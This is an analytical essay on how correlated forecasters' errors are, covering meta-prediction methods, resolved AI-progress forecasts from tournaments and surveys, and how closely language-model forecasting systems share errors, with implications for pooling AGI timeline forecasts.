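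Rilling also calculated, with hindsight, what multiple of the gap would have been best to add in each experiment. The best multiple was above 1 in all 12 experiments, above 2 in nine and above 5 in six. In the model, the best multiple is 1/(p × w), so a multiple above 5 corresponds to a slope below 0.2. Shared information seems to have dominated in those tasks, although people's mistakes in guessing about one another would also affect the multiple.

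These results show that meta-predictions help identify the direction of a crowd's error. They are weaker evidence that the slope accurately measures an error correlation, because a rough correction in the right direction is enough to improve an average.

Palley and Soll also found that both forecasts and meta-predictions in the coin experiments leaned towards 50 heads in 100, probably because some participants arrived believing that coins are usually fair. Minimal pivoting worked best for coins that were close to fair and worst for heavily biased ones. A shared expectation can therefore limit the correction when the truth is unusual.

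### Applying the methods to AGI

In LEAP's surveys, the same panel answers many questions, which produces the kind of table that the covariance method needs. But the individual forecasts of AGI's date would fill only one row, so an analyst would have to estimate from the other questions how much the panelists' information overlaps, and assume that it overlaps as much for AGI.

The estimate would also require a value for Var(Y). For the weight guesses, Satopää and colleagues set it slightly above the variance of the most variable guesser. That is a plausible shortcut for body weights, but there is no series of past AGI dates to show how much such dates vary. Suppose each forecaster's dates have a variance of 30, measured in squared years, and two forecasters' dates have a covariance of 15. If the prior has a standard deviation of 8 years, the correlation between their errors is 0.56. With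 10 years it is 0.79, and with 20 years it is 0.96. The same forecasts are consistent with all three correlations, so the result depends on how uncertain the reader thinks the AGI date was before seeing any forecasts.

No one has shown that AGI forecasters are calibrated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts cannot yet have a track record on AGI itself, whatever they know about AI systems. Their answers also change substantially with how a question is worded, but calibrated forecasts of a single event would not.

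The assumption of a common prior is doubtful too. In a 2025 survey cited in the same work, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. A gap that wide could equally come from different evidence or from different starting beliefs about how far AI can go. The partial information framework allows only the first explanation, so anyone using it to estimate overlap could mistake a difference in starting beliefs for a difference in information.

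Neither method can detect a shared bias, because moving every forecast and meta-prediction ten years later leaves the covariances and the slope unchanged. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes one possible shared bias, a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the forecast is made, though this finding rests on limited data. Both methods would give similar results whether dates cluster because of this habit or because of common evidence. Errors on resolved AI questions are more likely to reveal such a bias.

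Meta-predictions are at least practical to collect, because a single question about AGI is enough. If 67 people's forecasts had a standard deviation of 8 years, and their meta-predictions typically differed from the regression line by 5 years, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.08. A measured slope of 0.3 would then suggest a correlation between 0.55 and 0.85, provided people reason about others as the model assumes.

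Many psychologists believe that people overestimate how far others agree with them. If AGI forecasters do this, their meta-predictions lie too close to their own forecasts, and the slope of meta-predictions against forecasts is too steep. Suppose a forecaster whose own forecast is 2045 should expect the others to average 2038, but shifts that guess 30% of the way towards 2045. The forecaster would then say 2040.1. If everyone did likewise, the slope would rise from 0.3 to 0.51, and an analyst would infer a correlation of 0.49 when the model's true figure is 0.7, making the forecasters appear much more independent than they are.

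People also commonly make the opposite mistake, at least in the laboratory, by ignoring what their own information suggests about others. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) assigned each participant one of several types and asked them to guess another participant's type. Their own type was a clue to the answer. The study found little excessive projection, but between 50% and 70% of participants ignored the clue completely. An AGI forecaster who made this mistake would expect everyone else's dates to average 2035, whatever their own date. If 60% of the group did so and the rest reasoned correctly, the slope would fall to 0.12 and the inferred correlation would rise to 0.88. It isn't clear which mistake would be more common among people who discuss AGI timelines for a living and often know one another's published dates.

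People may also give shared evidence too little weight. In experiments reported by Ridley and Schilbach (2022), participants were much less sensitive to information others had discovered than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves. Suppose forecasters whose private evidence deserves a weight of 0.3 give it 0.5, and expect others to do the same. The slope is then 0.5, which suggests a correlation of 0.5, but the actual correlation is 0.3 because each person's own noisy evidence accounts for more of the error. Overweighting private evidence makes their forecasts more independent but individually less accurate.

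Surveys about AI have begun to collect meta-predictions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts to forecast when computers capable of subjective experience would first exist, and to forecast their peers' answers about timing. The median expert gave a 50% chance of such computers existing by 2050. The participants came largely from research groups and networks interested in the subject, so they probably knew more about one another's views than a random sample of AI researchers would.

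*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers a larger sample and shows how unreliable such guesses can be. AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that a system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. When about 270 of them guessed this median, their average guess was 44%. Another group of researchers gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%. Their median answer was 2050, as was their median guess about their own colleagues.

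If forecasters all misjudge their colleagues by the same amount, the slope needn't change, but a pivot can produce a badly wrong forecast. The minimal pivot, applied loosely to the 2034 figures, would lower the forecast from 25% to about 6%, and the neutral pivot would make it negative. Both pivots would leave the forecast at 2050 if applied to the medians from the other wording.

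## Who errs together on AI questions that have resolved?

Intermediate questions about AI have been resolving for several years, so researchers can calculate how correlated people's errors on them are. Most groups underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, although a few overestimated it. It is harder to tell how correlated the same people's errors about AGI will be.

### How to calculate the correlation

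An analyst starts by choosing resolved questions that the same people answered, leaving out any whose deadlines are still ahead. Including those would bias the sample, because a question about whether AI will pass a milestone by 2030 can resolve "yes" in 2026 but can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030. Suppose ten milestones each have a 30% chance of happening by 2030, everyone correctly gives 30%, and one of them happens early. An analyst who scored only that question would conclude that everyone's forecasts had been much too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the effect with forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus events. Only 35 of the events had scheduled resolution dates after the researchers collected their data, but those 35 visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasts looked.

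The errors then need a common scale, since some are in percentage points and others in dollars or years. A simple option is to divide the change each person expected by the change that occurred. If a score rises from 35% to 82% and someone had forecast 62%, they expected 27 points of a 47-point rise, or 57%. Another option is to find where the outcome fell within each person's stated range, which takes their uncertainty into account. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, did this for the Metaculus crowd. It also reversed the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that forecasts of too little progress always had errors of the same sign.

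For a yes-or-no question, the error is usually the stated probability minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses this measure to compare AI systems. Errors measured this way are highly correlated even among people who know nothing. If half the questions resolve "yes", and two people pick probabilities at random around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors have a correlation of about 0.86, entirely because both are ignorant of the outcomes.

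Once the errors are on one scale, the analyst applies the formula for r to each pair of forecasters. A group of 169 people contains 14,196 pairs, and with only a few dozen questions, some pairs will look very alike by chance. The analyst therefore shrinks each pair's correlation towards the group's average, and shrinks it more when the data are noisier.

Analysts often move each pair's correlation, r, toward the average on a transformed scale, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of r, where the noise is about the same size for every pair. With n independent questions, the noise variance is about 1/(n − 3), or 0.029 for 38 questions. If the transformed correlations vary across pairs with a variance of 0.04, noise accounts for about 71% of that variance, so each transformed estimate should move 71% of the way to the average. If the average correlation is 0.6, a pair that started at 0.8 would end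 at 0.67.

### Removing the common miss

Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated because the whole group missed in the same way, or because the two resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The errors below, in percentage points, are from an invented example in which three people forecast four benchmark scores.

| Forecaster | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
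|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −18 | −12 | −23 | −7 |
| Ben | −19 | −13 | −22 | −6 |
| Caro | −23 | −5 | −30 | −2 |
| Average | −20 | −10 | −25 | −5 |

Every pair has an error correlation of about 0.95 or more, because all three people forecast too low on every benchmark and had their largest errors on the same ones. Subtracting the group's average error on each benchmark removes this shared error. That leaves Ana with errors of +2, −2, +2 and −2, and Ben with +1, −3, +3 and −1, which have a correlation of 0.89. Caro's correlation with each of them is about −0.97.

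The correlation before subtraction limits the benefit of averaging, while the correlation afterward is useful for finding cliques. Ana and Ben may use the same method, and if so, someone pooling the forecasts might give them less combined weight.

Correlations calculated after subtracting the group's average error can't replace the original correlations, because the remaining errors must add up to zero on each question. If n people deviate from the group average by similar amounts, the correlations between their remaining errors average −1/(n − 1). For ten people that is about −0.11, even if all ten relied on the same report and made the same large mistake.

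### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate change took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-term threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The MATH benchmark consists of competition maths problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

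| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, superforecasters by a wider margin. Both found the Olympiad result the least expected and the QuALITY score the most expected. If each shortfall from 100% is treated as an error and each group's average shortfall is subtracted, the two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.97. With only four questions, though, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to above 0.99. Group figures also exaggerate how closely individuals agree, because much of the individual variation cancels out within each group.

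Both groups also expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

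Individuals' errors were far from perfectly correlated. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, which couldn't happen if everyone made identical errors. This figure can't be converted directly into a value of r, because it describes accuracy scores on a mixture of questions. The median did not clearly beat an algorithm that extended current trends, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that changed slowly.

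### LEAP and Todd's scoring

The newer LEAP forecasts show the same pattern on benchmarks. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The miss was large, but there were so few problems that solving a couple more changed the score considerably.

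In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. If the year ends at six hours, as Todd forecast, the three medians will be too low by 2.6, 2.5 and 3 hours. The errors would be almost the same even though the groups have very different training.

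Todd compared these forecasts and others with what had happened by October 2026. As a LEAP panelist, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Those forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July.

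The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of it happening that year.

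Todd attributes some personal forecasting misses to two mistakes in method. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters also chose halfway points, they would have shared an error without sharing any unpublished evidence. Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

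The October comparison was biased toward finding forecasts too low. Results could already show that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but they couldn't yet show that a forecast of a record score or time horizon was too high. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by year end, for example, might turn out too optimistic, but it couldn't be scored in October. Questions due at the end of 2025 don't have this problem. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, and the figure was 5.7%. But forecasters were broadly right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so they didn't underestimate AI on every question.

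### Forecasters who missed in other directions

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. The last column below shows the change the median respondent expected divided by the change that occurred. RE-Bench tests AI research, SWE-bench Verified tests real programming problems, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and Cybench tests cybersecurity.

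| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of change expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
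| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 661% |

These forecasters had no consistent bias on benchmarks. They were close on two, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Dividing by the actual change makes the last row look extreme, because public concern hardly changed.

The revenue question shows how a common source can produce a common error. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated number therefore explains perhaps $6 billion of a $14 billion shortfall. Most of the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8 times from the correct starting point, faster than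 most respondents thought likely.

Metaculus users erred in different directions on different types of AI questions. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament on AI progress that it had commissioned in 2019. The crowd had underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but had overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so there was no sign of overall bias across the 69 questions. Forecasters can therefore share errors even when their average error is near zero. For example, two people who are both too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power have strongly correlated errors.

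Most of the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions were too fast, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario described its authors' most likely path, which came earlier than their median forecasts, so grading it overstates how far they erred. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

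Todd judges that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic. Their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months.

| Forecasters | Benchmarks and AI capabilities | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | Too slow | Too optimistic about climate technology |
| Tournament superforecasters | Too slow, by more | Too optimistic about climate technology, by less |
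| LEAP panel | Mostly too slow | Revenue too low, among superforecasters |
| AI Digest respondents | Mixed | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Metaculus crowd, 2019–2023 | Too slow | Computing power and research papers too high |
| AI 2027 scenario | Too fast | Largest company's revenue too low |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast | |

Superforecasters and AI 2027 erred in opposite directions on many capability questions, so combining their forecasts would have reduced the error much more than adding more superforecasters. However, nearly everyone who forecast AI revenue guessed too low, so even the combined forecast would have been too low.

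### How little the data settle

None of these published results gives a correlation for each pair of individuals, and estimates from the available questions would be imprecise. If two people's errors have an observed correlation of 0.6 on ten independent questions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the two could be unrelated or almost interchangeable. With 38 independent questions, as many as have resolved in the tournament, the same observed correlation gives an interval of 0.35 to 0.77. An average of ten forecasts would be equivalent to 2.4 independent ones if the correlation were 0.35, and to 1.3 if it were 0.77.

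The real interval is wider, because AI questions are not independent. Epoch AI found that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. A single better model can raise all five at once. The tournament's 38 questions are more varied, but only because many concern other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and energy.

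A simple model shows why adding more benchmarks may not help. Suppose that AI progress as a whole surprises everyone by an amount T, which differs from year to year and has a standard deviation of 1. On each question, each forecaster also makes an individual error with the same standard deviation, independent of everyone else's. Over many years, the correlation between two forecasters is 0.5. In any one year, however, even thousands of questions would give a correlation of about

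r = T² / (T² + 1)

In a year when progress matches expectations, T is zero and the forecasters appear independent. If progress is instead two standard deviations faster than expected, the same forecasters using the same methods show a correlation of 0.8.

A good estimate therefore needs many separate periods, and forecasters' errors have differed across the available ones. Metaculus users showed no overall bias on the questions that had resolved by June 2023. The AI Digest respondents' results for 2025 were mixed, while most LEAP forecasts resolved so far have been too low. People also learn between periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which machine learning researchers and superforecasters at first badly underestimated scores on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year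 the researchers' forecasts were better calibrated but the superforecasters' were still too low, so the two groups' errors would have been less alike than in the first year.

### Do the results carry over to AGI?

Researchers who study expert judgement have long used questions with known answers to assess experts' opinions on questions whose answers are unknown. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts first answer a set of "seed questions" from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. The experts give a range for each quantity, and the analyst scores them on how narrow their ranges are and whether the true values fall inside them about as often as they should. Experts who score better then get more weight on the questions the analyst wants answered.

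Analysts can also use seed questions to estimate dependence between experts, by correlating the experts' errors on them. But a panel often has only about ten seed questions, so the correlation for any single pair has the very wide interval given above. Analysts can estimate a panel's average correlation somewhat better, but they still have to assume that the seed questions require the same kind of judgement as the unanswered ones.

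One reason to accept that assumption for AGI is that both kinds of forecast rely on some of the same evidence. METR's time horizons are the subject of a LEAP question and an input to the AI Futures Project's dates for superhuman AI, so someone who misjudges how quickly those horizons will grow is likely to misjudge both. There is also some evidence that forecasting moderately further ahead doesn't change accuracy much. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those less than a year ahead, although many AGI forecasts cover much longer periods.

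Longer forecasts have a mixed record. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* cites research by Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance after five years. In a later study, experts forecasting slow-changing features of world politics 25 years ahead did respectably, with an average squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. AGI may not resemble those features, so the later result only modestly supports transfer to AGI questions.

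Sempere also gives a reason short questions could teach the wrong habits. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year will happen about once in 50 years on average. Until it does, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. Similarly, people who learn that most things change slowly may do well on short questions and then all miss a sudden change. Their errors on resolved questions would reveal little about that shared bias, because the habit would mostly have made them more accurate.

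*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the calibration of prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket varied with the subject and the time left until resolution. Prices on political questions, for instance, were often too close to 50%. A correction that suits one subject and time horizon may be wrong for another, and the correlation between forecasters' errors could vary in the same way.

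The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a more direct test of whether short-run accuracy is related to long-run views. Its organisers compared participants' accuracy on resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so knowing who had been right about the resolved questions did little to identify which long-term estimates to trust.

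With only 169 people, this test could miss a real correlation between skill and beliefs. A true correlation of zero would usually produce an estimate between −0.15 and 0.15. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in accuracy scores, a real correlation of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.16, only just outside that range. More importantly, the test compares the beliefs of accurate and inaccurate people. It doesn't measure whether two people who err together on benchmarks will also err together on AGI, since two people's errors can match closely whether both are accurate or both are inaccurate.

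In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. Much of their disagreement about AGI must therefore be about something that the 2025 questions didn't settle.

Epoch AI describes a disagreement between Eli Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree crucially about how much we can learn from benchmark scores about progress towards AGI. They could make the same forecasts for every benchmark next year, and so have perfectly correlated errors on those questions, but still differ by decades about when AGI will arrive.

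Choosing better intermediate questions might help. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. They worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs most. Researchers could choose AGI seed questions the same way, by asking forecasters in advance which results would change their AGI dates. Errors on those questions would be more clearly connected to AGI than errors on whichever benchmarks happened to resolve.

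The tournament will also supply some longer-range results in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, both groups will have made another large error in the same direction, but this would be only one observation, based on one person's opinion.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what benchmarks leave out. Suppose an error about AGI's date is the sum of two independent parts, one from misjudging how fast measured capabilities will improve and the other from misjudging how much improvement AGI requires. If the first part makes up a share q of the error variance for every forecaster, the correlation between two forecasters' AGI errors is

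r = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂

Here r₁ is the correlation between their errors about the pace of improvement, and r₂ is the correlation between their errors about how much improvement AGI requires. Suppose we estimate from resolved questions that r₁ is 0.6. If q is 0.7, the AGI correlation could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.72 as r₂ goes from 0 to 1. If q is 0.3, the range is 0.18 to 0.88. More benchmark questions would make the estimate of r₁ more precise, but they wouldn't narrow either range, because r₂ and q depend on what AGI turns out to require.

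## How closely do AI forecasting systems share errors?

People have answered too few resolved questions about AI for anyone to measure well how correlated their errors are. Researchers can measure this better for language models because they can ask a model hundreds of resolved questions in a day. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.77 on 568 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval is 0.73 to 0.80.

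AI forecasts are also worth studying because they are now very good. Alexander reports that AI systems equal or beat top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. Good Judgment, a company that provides human superforecasts to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that another comparison used human forecasts from July 2024, made by people working largely alone. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournament.

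Convenience is one reason to consult these systems. When Alexander tried one for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters would have needed weeks.

### Three models and 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives the most direct measurement. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The prompt contained each question's title and background, and told the models to reply with a probability and no explanation. GPT-4o's errors had a correlation of 0.82 with Claude's and 0.75 with Gemini's, and Claude's had a correlation of 0.74 with Gemini's. The average is 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 1.3, but the standard formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), gives 1.18.)

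Some of the questions had resolved before the models finished training, so their training data might have included the answers. To check, the study flagged 154 questions on which all three models gave the actual outcome a probability above 95%. Without those questions the average correlation was 0.78, so leaked answers probably don't explain the result. The check would miss a question whose answer was in the training data of only one or two models.

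The study cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from 2014 work by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, and calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the human range doesn't come from people answering the same 568 questions. Shared ignorance alone can also produce a correlation as high as the models' on yes-or-no questions. Suppose 30% of questions resolve "yes", which gives outcomes a variance of 0.21. Suppose also that two calibrated forecasters each have an error variance of 0.17, close to the models' scores. Each forecast then explains 0.04 of the outcome variance. Even if the forecasters share no information, their errors have a covariance of 0.21 − 0.04 − 0.04, or 0.13, and a correlation of 0.76. Much of the measured 0.77 could therefore reflect shared ignorance rather than common training data.

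The evidence of a shared bias is clearer. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The published correlations exclude this bias because they are calculated after subtracting each model's average error. Including it raises the average correlation only slightly, to about 0.78.

The three models are old by late 2026 standards, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro dating from 2024, and all three were much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd. The crowd's average squared error was 0.084, while the best model's was 0.161. Current forecasting systems search for evidence and reason at length before answering, so their errors could be more or less correlated than those of the older models.

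### Which models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. This measure is less affected by ignorance alone. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

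On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate between two models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Models of similar size also agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. Someone who consults the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of companies.

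Models with different brand names can also be more closely connected than they appear. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Forecasting an AGI date is more like estimating a quantity than answering a multiple-choice question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Averaging one model's repeated answers removed the variation among them, which was almost entirely independent, but left the error that the model made on that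 question every time. On three other sets of questions, the correlation between different models ranged from 0.37 to 0.60, so no single figure applies to every task.

A strong shared bias can push the correlation between AI systems' errors close to 1. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, the calls were all "buy" 97% of the time. Whenever such a stock fell, all three were wrong, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. These results cover one market and mostly technology stocks, but they come from live calls by recent models, made before the outcomes occurred.

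### What adding bots to a team does

Metaculus's tournaments compare pooled AI forecasts with those of professional forecasters. In summer 2026, the team of ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −12 corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did.

In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots.

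Correlated errors can explain why the third to tenth bots added so little, but it is less clear why larger teams did worse. If the bots were equally accurate and every pair's errors were equally correlated, adding more bots wouldn't make the average worse. But when some pairs are more alike than others, near-copies can outweigh more distinct bots. For example, adding an exact copy of one of two equally accurate, independent bots raises the error variance of their average by 11%. Metaculus also added bots in order of their ranking, so each larger team included weaker bots, which probably explains at least part of the decline. The team scores alone can't separate this effect from that of near-copies.

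All ten of the top-ranked outside bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey said they used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine used the same version, GPT-5.4. Bots from different makers could therefore repeat the same model's mistakes.

Choosing different models can help more than adding bots. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers scored every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best team took two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Replacing Grok made the team's score about 1.7 points worse, even though Grok ranked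 only third on its own, while replacing Gemini or GPT-5 made it less than 0.1 points worse.

This study measured how similar the forecasts were, which is closely related to, but not the same as, how correlated their errors were. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact gains may not recur. The models received research gathered in advance, which probably made their forecasts more alike than if each had done its own research. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that evaluations of AI teams report both the diversity of the models and the overlap in their evidence.

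### Two systems that agree about 2040

Alexander asked two commercial systems whether the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

The two systems gave the rate a 7% and an 8.8% chance of halving, so their errors will be almost the same whatever happens. If the rate doesn't halve, the forecasts will be too high by 7 and 8.8 percentage points, and if it does, too low by 93 and 91.2. Their agreement is some evidence that neither answer was a fluke of one run or a misreading of the question. It is much weaker evidence that 7–9% is right, because both systems could have started from similar models, found the same articles about failed cold vaccines, or applied the same rule of thumb that ambitious projects usually fail.

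Agreement between forecasters is less informative when the probability is low, because most forecasters who think an event unlikely will give it less than 10%, and any two such answers are within 10 points of each other. On a question about a US–China treaty to slow AI, verified through data centres, FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The answers are only 1.2 points apart, but the second is more than twice the first, which would matter to a donor deciding whether to fund work on such a treaty. Alexander gave these answers little weight because the question seemed outside the range on which AI forecasters have proved themselves.

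An analyst could learn more by giving both systems several hundred questions that resolve soon and measuring the correlation of their errors. If the correlation were 0.77, the two systems would be equivalent to 1.13 independent forecasters on questions of that kind. Applying that figure to forecasts for 2040 would still require assuming that their errors are as correlated on distant questions as on near ones.

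### AGI forecasts made with AI

Forecasts of AGI from several AI systems should for now count as little more than one forecast. If each forecast's error has a standard deviation of 8 years and the correlation between errors is 0.77, averaging three forecasts lowers the standard deviation to 7.4 years, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 7.0. Both the correlation and the systems' accuracy could differ for AGI. AI systems, like human superforecasters, have underestimated AI progress. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and many AGI forecasts are conditional, including the AI Futures Project's.

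AI forecasts may also depend on human ones. Good Judgment cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its prompts. An AI system that searches the web for evidence about AGI is likely to find Metaculus's estimates and the AI Futures Project's dates. Averaging its answer with those forecasts would then count them twice.

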